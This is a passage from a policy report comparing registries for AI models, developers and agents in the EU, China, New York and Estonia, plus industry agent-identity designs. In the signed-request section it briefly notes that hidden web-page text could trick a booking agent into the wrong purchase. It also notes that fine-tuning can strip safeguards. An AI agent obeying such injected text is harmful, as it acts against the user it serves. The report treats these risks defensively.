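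A provider that does not register can face a fine, and national authorities can take its system off the market if it still refuses. The Act also forbids public authorities, but not private buyers, from using a high-risk system if they find that it is missing from the database. A company that wants to sell to city councils will therefore lose business if it does not register.

The EU also has a separate list for models, which is closer to the registry that Hadfield and her co-authors proposed in 2023. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations could pose large-scale risks. Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching this threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model is an exception. The Commission must publish a list of these models. It can also add a model whose developer has not notified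 it, which is an advantage over most registries, since they contain only what registrants choose to submit. However, the Commission first has to find out about the model.

### China's filings and permission to launch

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, has required companies to file some of their algorithms since March 2022. The rules first covered recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in an app. A company had to file if its service could influence public opinion or mobilise people, which describes most large consumer apps. It had to file within ten working days of launch and then display its filing number. The regulator published the first list in August 2022, with 30 entries, including algorithms from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance.

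Further rules took effect in August 2023 for generative AI services, such as chatbots, that are open to the public in mainland China. Services that could influence public opinion now also needed a security assessment and, in practice, the regulator's approval before launch. Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to everyone at the end of that month, after receiving approval. Shortly before the rules took effect, Apple removed some ChatGPT-like apps from its Chinese app store. App stores can therefore act as a second checkpoint, since a company that evades the regulator still needs a way to reach phone users.

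According to the regulator, 302 generative AI services had completed the filing by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year. The total reached 346 by the end of March 2025. Apps that call a model someone else has already filed need only a simpler registration with a local office, and the regulator counted them separately. Each of these apps has to give the name and filing number of the model it uses. This links two of the levels at which a registry can work, the deployed system and the underlying model. None of the other three schemes makes a similar link for ordinary apps.

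Critics regard the system mainly as a tool of censorship, and there is good evidence for this. In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that officials were testing companies' models with batches of questions, many about political subjects and President Xi Jinping. Technical guidance issued that February told companies to prepare at least 2,000 test questions and to achieve acceptable answers at least 90 percent of the time. The first of its five risk categories was content that violates "core socialist values", but others covered discrimination, unfair business practices and violations of people's rights, so the assessment was not only about politics.

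The public learns little from the list. Sheehan and Du of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace studied the algorithm filings in 2022 and found that the public versions contained much less information than companies had to give the regulator.

Companies file largely because they must do so before launch, but this requirement also lets the government decide which chatbots people may use. Hadfield and her co-authors proposed registration without licensing. The difference depends on whether officials must accept every complete form. If they can refuse one because they dislike the model's answers, registration becomes licensing. A law could prevent this by listing the few permitted grounds for refusal and letting companies appeal to an independent court.

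### New York's register of large developers

New York's RAISE Act bars a "large frontier developer" from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. Frontier models are those trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in the 2023 federal order. A large developer is one whose revenue, including that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). The registration portal opened on 10 November 2026, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register.

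The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires a company's entry to give its names and addresses, its major owners and three people whom officials can contact. For a private company, the owners include anyone with a stake of 5 percent or more. The statute does not expressly require a list of the company's models. The company must renew this statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially or it transfers ownership of a frontier model. Registered companies share the cost of the state's oversight.

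A new state office called DIGIT reads the statements and publishes a list of the companies that have filed. It also receives reports of serious safety incidents, which every frontier developer must send within 72 hours, even if it is too small to register. These reports are exempt from New York's public records law, so the public depends on DIGIT to act on them. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange the reports through a secure platform that financial regulators already use.

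A company that fails to register faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus whatever it owes towards the cost of oversight. The daily penalty adds up to $365,000 a year, or about 0.07 percent of revenue for the smallest company covered. The Act's penalties are much larger when a large developer fails to submit a required report or makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk. In those cases, the attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, according to EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026).

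California and Illinois regulate many of the same companies. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that California's law took effect in January 2026 and that Illinois's will take effect in 2027. California requires the same published safety frameworks and transparency reports as New York, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*, but has no register of developers and generally allows 15 days to report an incident. Illinois will require large developers to have an independent audit every year from 2028. An audit can show whether a company follows its own safety framework, which registering the company and publishing the framework cannot. StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026) describes a New York proposal for audits by state-licensed auditors and possible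 limits on the computing power that companies may use.

California manages without a register because the large developers are already well known. New York's list adds a named contact who has to answer officials' questions, a record of who owns private companies, and a way to bill the companies. These benefits are modest but useful, and the list places little burden on the companies.

### How the four compare on the recurring causes of failure

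| Possible cause of failure | US federal reports | EU database | China's filings | New York's register |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checkpoint | None | Public authorities only | Approval before launch | None, but operating unregistered is unlawful |
| Few readers | One federal bureau | Regulators and the public, with some entries closed | Mainly the regulator | DIGIT, with a public list of names |
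| Unclear scope | Low risk | High risk | Some risk | Low risk |
| Weak binding | Low risk | Systems change after registration | Filing number on the service | Low risk |
| Stale entries | Quarterly reports | Providers must keep entries current | Companies must report changes | Renewal every two years, or on a material change |
| Too many registrants for the staff | 0 to 15 companies | Unknown, possibly thousands | Hundreds of generative AI services | Probably fewer than a few dozen |

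The EU database has the most in common with the registries that failed. Its scope depends on how someone uses a system, so a company has to interpret the law to know whether to register and which kind of entry to make. The proposed EU robot register and the UK algorithm register both had trouble with scope. The database also needs many more registrants than the UK register, and the EU cannot put pressure on private companies as easily as the UK government can on its own departments. The checkpoint for public authorities should improve coverage of the systems they buy, but I expect coverage of software sold to private employers to be much lower.

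New York's register is unlikely to fail for any of these reasons, but it faces a greater political or legal danger. In December 2025 President Trump ordered a task force to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy (Spangler 2026, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). An executive order cannot by itself cancel a state law, so the administration would have to persuade a court or Congress to override it. The register is therefore better protected than the federal reporting duty was, though a court could still strike it down, as one did with drone registration for hobbyists.

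### Why a short list is easier to enforce

Governor Kathy Hochul announced DIGIT's first full-time hire in September 2026. Even one person could phone every company on a list of a few dozen in a week, whereas the FCC's small CB units had to police millions of licence holders.

Large developers are also easy to find. They sell products under their own names, raise money from investors and need enormous computing clusters, which only a few companies can supply. Suppose a company registers when c < b + pF, where c is the cost of registering, b is the benefit, p is the chance of being caught and F is the penalty. For a well-known developer p is close to 1, whereas for a hobbyist with a drone it was close to 0. The New York penalty can therefore work even though it is small. Even if registering has no benefit, a company should still do it if the paperwork and loss of privacy cost less than $365,000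 a year. The oversight charge doesn't affect the decision, since the company owes it either way.

Regulators can also follow up with a company in ways that are impractical with a million people. They can ask for a missing answer, compare a statement with what the company has told investors, and notice when a contact stops replying. Many LEI records have lapsed, but a regulator could keep a register of thirty companies almost entirely up to date with calendar reminders.

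Registration does not ensure that companies tell the truth. An official can see that a developer has registered, but cannot tell from the entry whether its safety tests were adequate or its staff concealed an incident. Checking that takes a lot of time, experts, access to the model and probably whistleblowers.

### What a list of developers misses

The list is short because it omits most of the industry, including the people who run copies of models. When a developer releases a model's weights, anyone can download them and run the model on rented computers. A register can identify the developer, but not the thousands of people and companies using copies. If one of them uses a copy to commit fraud, the police can learn from the register only who trained the model, which they could probably have found out from its name.

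Fine-tuned versions are even harder for registries to handle. Fine-tuning means training an existing model a little further, usually to make it better at a particular task. It takes a tiny fraction of the computing used to train the original, and it can remove the model's safeguards. A start-up with $5 million in revenue that fine-tunes a downloaded model does not have to register in New York, however dangerous the result. The original developer's entry, even if accurate, may be a poor guide to how the new version behaves.

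These rules only partly cover foreign developers. The proposed US federal rule covered American citizens, permanent residents and companies, along with anyone located in the United States. A Chinese company training a model in China would not have had to report, even if Americans used the model every day. The New York and EU rules depend more on where a company does business, so they can reach foreign developers that sell there. But they are hard to enforce against a developer that publishes its weights from abroad and has no office, customers or bank account in the jurisdiction. China's rules leave out services that are not open to the public in mainland China.

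Computing thresholds also become less reliable as developers learn to train models more efficiently. Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule* describes these thresholds, which US officials also used in export controls on model weights, as a proxy for a model's capabilities. If the computing needed for a given level of ability falls to a third each year, a dangerous model that takes 1.2 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 4 × 10^25 a year from now.

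| Years from now | Operations needed for the same ability | Above New York's 10^26? | Above the EU's 10^25? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 × 10^26 | Yes | Yes |
| 1 | 4 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 2 | 1.3 × 10^25 | No | Yes |
| 3 | 4.4 × 10^24 | No | No |

After one year, a developer could build an equally dangerous model without coming under New York's law. Computing also gets cheaper, so more companies can afford to train models above the threshold, including models that are no longer especially capable. In September 2024 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that 10^26 operations exceeded the training compute of all or virtually all models in use, and it planned to update the threshold as technology advanced. The amended AI Act requires the Commission to change the EU's threshold when necessary. In New York, DIGIT is to recommend changes to the law, but the legislature would have to pass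 them.

Lowering the threshold would catch the efficient models but also many ordinary ones, making the list too long to enforce. The EU's rules for models handle this better because the Commission can designate a model below the threshold if it is capable enough. However, someone must then test models that their developers have not reported, which is slower and more expensive than counting operations.

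### Registering developers in place of models

The best argument for registering developers is that companies change more slowly than models. A developer may release several models a year and update each many times, and nobody has a good rule for when an update becomes a new model. A register of companies avoids that question. It also covers risks before release that a register of released models would miss, such as theft of the weights or an accident with a model that only the company's own staff use. And if the law applies according to company size, a developer cannot avoid registering by keeping its training runs just under a compute threshold such as 10^26 operations.

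Company size is an imperfect test too. New York uses revenue from the previous year, so a start-up that raises $2 billion from investors but has no revenue would not have to register, even if it trained one of the most powerful models in the world. It would still have to report serious incidents. Ball and Ramakrishnan, who favour regulating developers, suggested using spending on AI research as a trigger, which would cover this start-up. New York's registration rule also applies only to companies that have trained a frontier model, which is defined by computing power, so it still has the problems of a computing threshold.

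The argument for registering models is that harm comes from particular models, and people need to know about them. An investigator who learns that an agent ran on a certain version of a model will want that version's test results and known faults rather than the company's address. Copies of a model may also stay in use for years after its developer closes or stops supporting it, and the model's entry would still describe them. The registry that McKernon and colleagues proposed would preserve this kind of information.

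A registry can cover both developers and models, and it makes sense to register developers first and have each one list its models. The developer remains responsible for its entry, and officials have only a few people to contact if it is incomplete. New York could probably do this without new legislation, since the statute lets DIGIT decide what else the disclosure statement must contain, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) confirms that the office can make rules. The list should include models that the developer has withdrawn but whose weights are still circulating.

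Even a combined register would not identify individual agents. China has written a separate standard for that.

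## Government-issued identities for agents in Estonia and China

Estonia plans to let people register a second official number, an agent code, for software that acts on their behalf. On 12 November 2026, the cabinet approved a bill to create the code. China has 2026 guidance on how agents should identify themselves and connect to one another. The Estonian code would identify the person behind an agent, whereas the Chinese codes identify the agents themselves. Neither gives a shop or a tax office a reliable way to detect an agent that doesn't declare itself.

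### Estonia's personal codes

Every resident of Estonia has an eleven-digit personal code. Government registers, banks, pharmacies and schools all file their records under it, so they can exchange data and know it refers to the same person. *Built for Delegation* (Ilves, 2026) explains how the agent code would build on this. Ilves, a former chief information officer of the Estonian government, supports the plan but writes in a personal capacity.

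The personal code is not secret. It appears on invoices and class lists, but a stranger who learns it can't use it alone to log in or sign a document. That also requires a credential, such as an ID card or the phone-based Mobile-ID or Smart-ID, and its PINs.

Estonians also use these codes to act for one another. An accountant files a company's taxes by logging in as herself, and the tax office's system checks what the company has allowed her to do. Parents can see their children's prescriptions in a similar way, and a company can let one employee prepare payments that only a board member may approve. Each delegation is recorded, and the permissions can be very narrow. Ilves counted more than 191 permissions he could grant for tax and customs reporting alone.

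### How the agent code would work

Software can already prepare a tax return, but this system has no way to identify it. If someone lets an agent use their login, the tax office's records show only that person. The agent can also do anything the user can, including things the user never meant to allow. When the government announced the plan in June, it said it didn't want people to have to give AI assistants access to all their rights, services and data.

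Ilves described the design as it stood in August. Suppose a taxpayer, Kadri, wants an agent to prepare her tax return but not submit it.

1. Kadri applies for an agent code. She is the applicant, not the company that built the agent.
2. She receives a number in the same format as her personal code, probably starting with 9. The first digit of an ordinary code shows the holder's sex and century of birth, and none starts with 9, so officials could recognise an agent code at a glance.
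3. The state stores the new code in a separate register, which links it to Kadri.
4. Kadri grants the code a permission, for example to view her income data and fill in a draft until the end of March.
5. The agent connects to the tax office under the new code. The tax office looks up the link to Kadri and the permission, and lets the agent prepare the draft. Kadri checks it and submits it herself.

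The fifth step is the least settled, because the government is still working out how services would check an agent's authority. If the check works as intended, the tax office could recognise an agent that uses an agent code, but it still couldn't distinguish an agent using Kadri's login from Kadri.

| Who prepares the return | Whose code the tax office receives | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Kadri | Kadri's personal code | Everything Kadri can do |
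| Her accountant | The accountant's personal code | What Kadri has allowed |
| An agent using Kadri's login | Kadri's personal code | Everything Kadri can do |
| An agent using an agent code | Kadri's agent code | What Kadri has allowed |

### One code for a person's machines

Ilves describes the code as a machine identity for the person, which any number of agents could use, so it would not identify a particular agent. He cites an argument from Taavi Kotka, who once held the same government post, that giving each agent an official number would be impractical because a person may run dozens of agents in dozens of versions on a single day.

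This avoids the hardest problem in registering software, deciding what counts as one agent. Kadri could replace her tax software every year and keep the same code, and nobody would have to update the register when the developer released a new version. The FAA made a similar choice in 2015 when it gave each drone hobbyist one number for all their aircraft.

The drawback is that the code reveals little about the software. If a popular agent began to misreport people's income, the tax office could not use the register to find everyone who used it. Even for Kadri alone, it might be unclear which of her agents had made a mistake, and suspending her code would stop all of them. Recording which product was acting, either in the permissions or in the services' logs, would solve much of this. But somebody would have to keep that information current, and much of the appeal of Ilves's design is that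 it avoids this work.

Much of the press coverage got the plan wrong. Ilves complains about headlines that said Estonia would give AI bots legal rights, and about a former minister who wrote of an official "non-human member of society". The code would give an agent no more legal standing than a number plate gives a company car. The plan therefore avoids the argument over "electronic persons" that probably hurt the European Parliament's robot register. The Estonian government's own announcement, *Estonia to become first country to create digital identities for AI agents* (2026), contributed to the confusion.

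### From the announcement to the bill

The announcement on 17 June 2026 followed a meeting of an AI advisory board that Prime Minister Kristen Michal had set up. It covered agents acting for people, companies and other organisations. Users would be able to limit an agent to viewing data, for instance, or to making payments up to a set amount. Michal said it had to be clear on whose behalf an agent was acting, with what rights, and who was ultimately responsible.

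Liina Vahtras, the minister for the economy and industry, took the plan forward and, in September, presented the idea of a registration framework to an international business audience in *Before we power businesses with AI agents* (2026). By late October, the government had left businesses out of the first stage. According to Daily Baltic's *Experts warn Estonia’s AI agent registration plan is dangerous* (2026), which summarizes a report by the public broadcaster ERR, the original plan let individuals and companies register several agents. Under the narrower version, only individuals can register, with one agent each, and the government will assess the results before going further.

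The effect of the one-code limit depends on what the code identifies. If it identifies Kadri's machines in general, as Ilves proposes, she can use as many agents as she likes. If it identifies a single agent, she would have to choose between her tax software and her shopping assistant, or run them under a code meant for one. Vahtras has said that the codes would not give agents identities of their own, which is closer to Ilves's proposal.

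Leaving out companies is a bigger loss. Companies file tax returns and reports all year and already delegate much of this work, so they have more use for an agent with limited powers than most individuals do. It is also unclear whether an accountant could pass a client's permissions on to the accountant's agent. Still, starting with individuals is a reasonable way to find faults before a mistake can affect a company's whole payroll.

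The ministry allowed 12 days for comments on the draft, according to *Министр экономики хочет ускорить принятие закона об ИИ-агентах, критики призывают к осторожности* (2026), an article in Деловые ведомости, a Russian-language business newspaper in Estonia. Practitioners, state agencies and lawyers criticised the draft. The State Chancellery, which supports the prime minister, was the only government body to approve it by the deadline. The other ministries' silence doesn't necessarily mean they opposed it, as 12 days may have been too short for them to reach a view.

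The cabinet approved the bill anyway, less than three weeks after ERR reported the criticism. *Estonia's Code for AI* (Teige, 2026) reports that the bill would amend the Public Information Act, which governs state databases. Supporters called the plan a bold step and critics called it a publicity stunt, according to *Правительство одобрило создание кода для ИИ-агентов, вызвавшее критику* (Деловые ведомости, 2026).

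The Riigikogu, Estonia's parliament, still has to pass the bill the cabinet approved, and the next parliamentary election is due in March 2027. If the bill has not passed by then, it would probably have to start again under a new government, which might not want it. The US reporting duty for large AI models and the attestation policy for software suppliers both ended after a change of administration. Once passed, an act of parliament would be harder to undo than either of those.

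### Cybernetica's objections

The most detailed criticism came from Cybernetica, an IT company that helped design Estonia's digital government. It called the draft incomplete, contradictory and possibly dangerous in 11 pages of comments to the ministry, and recommended that other ministries not approve it.

Arne Ansper, a development manager at Cybernetica, told ERR that registering an agent does not make it secure. The agent would also need a strong method of proving its identity and signing, comparable to an ID card, Mobile-ID or Smart-ID. If agents had a weaker method and people gave them broad powers, Estonia's digital services would become less secure overall.

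Ilves's account of the personal code supports this. If the number is only an address, so is an agent code, and a criminal who learned Kadri's agent code could try to use it. Kadri's ID card and PINs protect her today. But if her agent had the same access to her tax account with weaker authentication, an attacker would target the agent instead of trying to break these protections.

Giving an agent a strong credential is harder than giving one to a person. Kadri keeps her card in her purse and has memorized her PINs. Her agent runs without her, perhaps on a foreign company's computers, so its secret key must be available to the software at any hour. Anyone who hijacks the agent can use the key too. Narrow permissions limit the damage. If the agent can only fill in drafts, for example, a hijacker can't use it to empty a bank account. This is a good argument for the delegation part of the plan,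 but it makes the permissions at least as important as the number.

Vahtras replied that the codes were meant to help people distinguish themselves from machines acting in their name. This addresses the fear that Estonia was turning software into a legal person, but not Ansper's point that a service must be able to trust the distinction. Ilves comes closer to addressing that point, because in his design an agent would authenticate itself using the machine identity. He and Ansper may largely agree on what a finished system needs. The dispute is more about whether to pass the law before the rest of the system exists.

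Passing the law first has some advantages. Services have little reason to adapt their systems to a code that nobody has, and a legal basis would let the government start testing with volunteers. But rushing can lead to setbacks, as when a court struck down part of the FAA's hastily issued drone rule. Estonia faces a different risk, which is that if an early agent code led to a well-publicised theft, people might lose some trust in the whole identity system, which is worth far more than the code.

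### Whether services will use the code

A separate project addresses how services would check an agent. According to *Reason Reserve / Aruait*, a project page from the Estonian Information System Authority (RIA), the agent code covers the user's side of delegation, while this project covers the public service's side. It has a budget of €1 million and runs from May 2026 to April 2028.

The project distinguishes between an agent reading information, taking an action such as submitting an application, and obtaining a person's approval or signature. Permission for one should not imply permission for another. In Kadri's case, the tax office would need to know that her agent may read her income data but not submit the return, and that only Kadri may sign. The project will also consider what services need to know about the agents themselves and who is responsible for them, which could fill some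 of the gaps left by a code that identifies only the person.

RIA plans to test all of this on one selected service. If parliament passes the bill quickly, people could have agent codes well before most services can use them. US drone owners faced a similar problem when they had to broadcast Remote ID signals that many police forces could not receive. The Estonian code has better prospects, because public services have already checked delegated permissions millions of times and would be extending a system they know. But most people would have no reason to apply for a code that only one service accepts.

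Private services are a further problem, especially abroad. One of Vahtras's examples of why agents need regulation was an agent that uses the user's credit card to buy a flight and choose a seat. A foreign airline has no reason to look up a code in an Estonian register, and the code would not stop the airline's website from charging the card. A spending limit set by Kadri's bank would protect her better.

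### Agents that do not declare themselves

Kadri can also skip the agent code and let the agent work in her browser after she has logged in. The tax office will then receive her personal code, as it does now, and treat every click as hers. An undeclared agent can do more than a declared one, which is limited by its permissions. This gives a user in a hurry a reason not to register the agent. CB radio users also had a reason not to get a licence, because it made them easier to punish than their unlicensed neighbours.

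The draft would let people register a code, but neither the June announcement nor RIA's plan mentions a service that would refuse an agent without one. Even a duty to declare agents would be hard to enforce, because a service can't refuse an agent it doesn't recognize, and it can't tell an agent using Kadri's browser from Kadri herself.

Signatures are the most promising checkpoint. An agent in Kadri's browser can fill in a form, but someone has to enter a PIN to sign it, and with Mobile-ID and Smart-ID this happens on her phone. If services required a new signature before every payment, submission or change of address, an undeclared agent would have to stop and wait for Kadri, while a declared agent with the right permission could finish routine tasks alone. That would give people a reason to register without requiring anyone to detect agents. The extra signatures would also annoy people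 who don't use agents, so services could sensibly require them only for actions that are hard to reverse. The checkpoint would fail if Kadri gave the agent her PIN and a way to use it.

Without such a checkpoint, the code has to attract users through the protection it offers. Suppose an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of wrongly paying out €5,000, and the code would cap the payment at €200. The expected loss falls from €5 a year to 20 cents, so the code is worth €4.80 a year. Many people would not spend half an hour setting up permissions for that. If the chance were 1 in 50, the code would be worth €96 a year, and far more people would set them up. Ordinary users will probably underestimate the risk until something goes wrong, so a bank that wants its customers to use limited agents may have to make them the easiest option in its app.

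The code could also help in disputes. Now, if an agent makes a payment through Kadri's login, the bank's log attributes it to her. If the log included her agent code, it would show that software made the payment and what she had allowed it to do. She might still have to bear the loss, but the dispute would start from a more accurate record. This helps only honest users who declare their agents. A fraudster would leave the code out, so a missing code doesn't show whether a person or software was using the login.

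Most of the other causes of failure look less serious in Estonia. The state already has a reliable list of residents and their codes, so officials would not have to build one. A single code per person is also easy to keep current. Permissions with an expiry date end even if the user forgets to remove them. Checking is automatic, so a large number of registrants would not overwhelm a small staff as it did at the FCC. The plan's weak points are the credential and the lack of a service that requires the code.

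### China's guidance on connecting agents

China's document, GB/Z 185-2026, is about connecting agents to one another. It covers identity codes, registration, credentials, discovery and tool use, which work together when agents from different companies have to cooperate. For example, a travel-booking agent that needs a room could use discovery to find a hotel chain's agent. Identity codes identify the two agents to each other, and registration puts those codes on record. Credentials let each agent prove that its code is its own, and rules for tool use cover how an agent calls on other software, such as a payment service.

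In principle, this addresses Ansper's complaint about Estonia, because the same framework covers both credentials and codes. But numbering each agent brings back the question that Ilves's design avoids, because someone has to decide whether a new version of the hotel's agent needs a new code and whether a thousand copies running at once share one. If the copies share a code, an investigator can identify the product but not the copy that made a bad booking. If each copy has its own, the register could gain entries every second, and most would be out of date within the hour.

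The document is technical guidance, which China labels GB/Z to distinguish it from compulsory national standards (GB) and recommended ones (GB/T). Ignoring it does not by itself break the law, unlike launching a chatbot in China without the required filings.

A standard also needs an organisation to issue the identities. For the hotel to rely on a code, that organisation has to check who is behind the agent, keep the register and withdraw codes from agents that misbehave. A single state register would make it easier to trace an agent to a company or person, but it could give the government a detailed record of what people use agents for. If each large technology company ran its own register, that record would be spread across the companies, which would have to accept one another's codes for the system to work.

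Chinese regulators could make the guidance's codes mandatory by writing them into a binding rule. Large shopping and payment platforms could require the codes sooner by refusing connections from agents without one. That would block agents without codes from a platform's official channel for software, but it wouldn't stop an agent from opening the platform's ordinary app on its user's phone and tapping the buttons, unless the platform could tell those taps from a person's.

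## Agent registries built by industry and standards bodies

Companies and standards bodies are designing IDs for agents without waiting for governments, and a few of the designs are already in use. Most rely on digital signatures. The designs differ mainly in who issues an agent's identity and who has to check it.

### One signed request

Suppose that Dana wants a hotel room for no more than $300 and asks an AI agent to book it. A company called Wayfare runs the agent in the cloud. (Dana and Wayfare are invented.)

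1. Wayfare makes a pair of keys. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard address on its own website.
2. Dana logs in to the hotel's website and gives the agent permission to book one room, for up to $300, before Friday. The hotel's login system sends Wayfare a token, which is a signed note that records this permission and names the agent's key.
3. The agent writes a booking request and signs it with the private key. It sends the request with the signature, a list of what the signature covers, the address of Wayfare's key directory, and the token.
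4. The hotel's server fetches the public key from the directory and checks the signature.
5. The server checks that the token is genuine, names the same key, covers this booking and has not expired, and that Dana has not cancelled it.
6. The hotel applies its own rules, such as a maximum number of rooms per customer. It then accepts or refuses the booking.

*HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026) proposes the signing method as an internet standard. Meunier and Major work at Cloudflare and Google. The token comes from OAuth, an older standard that people use when they give one app access to their calendar in another. No single standard covers the whole exchange.

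The check in step 4 is arithmetic. In a toy version of RSA, a common signature method, Wayfare's public key is the pair 33 and 3, and its private key is 7. To sign the message "4", the agent raises 4 to the power of 7, divides by 33 and keeps the remainder, which is 16. The hotel raises 16 to the power of 3, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 4, which matches the message. If someone had changed the message to "5" on the way, the remainder would not match. Real keys are hundreds of digits long, so nobody can feasibly work out the private key from the public one.

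A valid signature proves only that the sender could use Wayfare's private key. Wayfare could still be dishonest, since a fraudster can buy a domain name, publish a key there and sign every request correctly. The agent could also be doing something Dana didn't want. Hidden text on a web page might trick the agent into booking the wrong hotel, and the agent would sign that request too. The token would at least stop it from spending more than $300.

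### Who issues the IDs and who checks them

| Design | Who issues the ID | What it identifies | Who has to check it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed web traffic | The agent's operator, through its own domain name | The operator | Each website, or a company that filters its traffic |
| Agent Name Service | A registration authority | A named agent | Other agents and services |
| Drake's registry | Competing registrars | An agent, tied to a physical device at the higher tiers | Any service that wants to |
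| Microsoft Entra Agent ID | The company that uses the agent | An agent inside that company | The company's own systems |
| LEI credentials | Issuers accredited by the LEI's operator | The organisation behind the agent | Banks, suppliers and other business partners |

Company directories have the best prospects. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) describes Microsoft Entra Agent ID as a managed directory that also enforces a company's access rules. The company that lists an agent also controls the files and programs the agent needs, so from the first day it can check agents against the directory and lock out any that are not listed. But the directory does not help a hotel that receives a booking from a stranger's agent.

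Other lists mainly help software find agents and tools. The registry for the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect AI models to outside tools, accepts entries from anyone with a GitHub account and, if an entry uses a domain name, requires proof that the submitter controls it. Under Google's Agent2Agent protocol, an operator posts a description of its agent, called an agent card, on the operator's own website. Both help businesses that want customers, but a scammer can stay out of them or post an agent card that makes the agent look better than it is.

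GLEIF, the foundation that runs the LEI, wants to extend it to agents. A company can already hold a digitally signed version of its LEI and use it to issue credentials to its staff. GLEIF argues in a September 2026 paper that agents need this kind of verified company identity to make payments. McConvey (2026) reports in *Verifiable LEI model answers who sent an AI agent* that the credentials would also show what an agent may do and for how long. This would suit a manufacturer whose agent orders steel from a new supplier, but not Dana, who is not a company, and most small firms have no LEI. Lapsed LEIs would be less of a problem, because a supplier's software could easily refuse them.

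### A registry modelled on domain names

Two designs copy the domain name system, which turns a name, such as a website's address, into a computer's location. In the Agent Name Service, a program looks up an agent by name and gets the agent's location and a certificate for checking its key.

*Agent Identity Registry System* (Drake, 2026) proposes dividing the work of running a registry as the domain name system does. A governance body would set the rules, one operator would hold the master database, and competing registrars would enrol agents. Each agent would get a permanent ID of 20 random consonants. Vowels are excluded because an ID that spelled a word would be worth hoarding.

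The registry would sort IDs into five tiers by how well the agent's key is protected.

| Tier | Where the key is | Does each identity need its own device? |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign | A security chip in a computer | Yes |
| Portable | A smart card or security token | Yes |
| Enclave | A protected part of a processor | No |
| Virtual | A cloud provider's protected key or simulated chip | No |
| Declared | Ordinary software | No |

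The top two tiers are meant to stop one person from creating many fake agents. If a security token costs $50, 10,000 portable identities cost $500,000, while 10,000 declared identities cost almost nothing. This works only if there is a single master database, because two separate registries would each give the same token an identity.

The protection depends on honest registrars. Drake concedes that a dishonest one could invent devices and that the master database could not detect this. The rule also ties a chip permanently to its first identity, so the buyer of a used computer may be unable to use it for a top-tier ID. An honest company that runs thousands of agents in a rented data centre would probably have to use the virtual tier, which a well-funded spammer could use too.

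Drake's record would leave out the operator's contact details. A registrar could collect them, but the design does not require it to. A website could therefore use the ID to recognise an agent it had dealt with before, but not to find out whom to sue. No one could revoke an agent's identity, so each website would have to block bad agents itself.

The design is one person's draft, and the standards bodies have not endorsed it. Drake runs the registrar that has tried it out, as well as both services listed as accepting its IDs, an email service and a chat site for agents.

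### What happened to the records of domain owners

Domain names are part of this system as well as an analogy for it. The signed request identifies Wayfare to the hotel only as the owner of a domain name. If the booking turns out to be fraudulent, the hotel will want to know who that owner is.

For years, anyone could look up who owned a domain name through a public service called WHOIS. ICANN, the nonprofit organisation that coordinates domain names, required the companies that sell them to collect each owner's name and contact details, but these were often wrong. In 2005, GAO estimated that 5 percent of the names ending in .com, .net or .org had patently false contact details, such as a phone number of all nines. It reported 45 of these to ICANN, and a month later 33 were still uncorrected. NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, ran a stricter test for ICANN by trying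 to trace and contact a sample of owners, and reported in 2010 that only about 23 percent of the records were fully accurate.

When the EU's General Data Protection Regulation took effect in May 2018, ICANN allowed domain sellers to hide owners' contact details worldwide, including those of companies, which the regulation does not protect. Interisle Consulting Group estimated in 2021 that the public could not identify the owners of 86.5 percent of domains, up from 24 percent before the change. Some of these owners were using paid privacy services, which existed long before 2018.

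An investigator without a court order now has to ask the domain seller for the owner's details, and the seller decides whether to release them. In November 2023, ICANN launched a service that passes on these requests, but sellers did not have to join it. ICANN's current policy normally gives sellers up to 30 days to answer, while the EU's NIS2 cybersecurity law sets a limit of 72 hours for the businesses it covers. Even with the shorter limit, an agent can do a great deal before the investigator gets an answer, and the name provided may be false.

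Yet the domain name system does its main job well. Browsers can't find a website by name unless the name is registered, so coverage is nearly complete. An error in a website's technical record takes the site offline until the owner fixes it, while an error in the owner's postal address breaks nothing. LEI records likewise stayed current where someone checked the expiry date. Agent registries will probably keep accurate keys, because a wrong key makes every request fail, but they will keep accurate names of responsible people only if somebody checks them.

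### The US standards agency's project

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began its work on agent IDs in February 2026 with a concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper proposed a project to show how companies can apply existing identity standards to agents. The candidate standards included one that gives programs cryptographic identities, one for creating and removing accounts across many systems, and OAuth.

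Several of their questions for the public were very basic, such as which facts an agent's identity should include, whether these should last only as long as a task, and whether the identity should belong to the software, the hardware or the organisation. NIST received more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a conference session in November.

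The project will start with agents that a company runs on its own systems. Booth and colleagues left out agents from untrusted outside sources, though a later stage could cover agents that serve the public. This order makes sense for a laboratory, because a company can control its own agents and measure the results. But it postpones the case that prompted most of the calls for agent registries, where a business has to deal with an agent it knows nothing about.

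NIST's August 2026 blog post *Back to the Future*, which draws on the responses, reports that people commonly share their own passwords with agents, and that companies give agents keys that last for months and allow far more access than the agents need. NIST thinks people will keep sharing their passwords with consumer agents unless the secure method is also the easy one.

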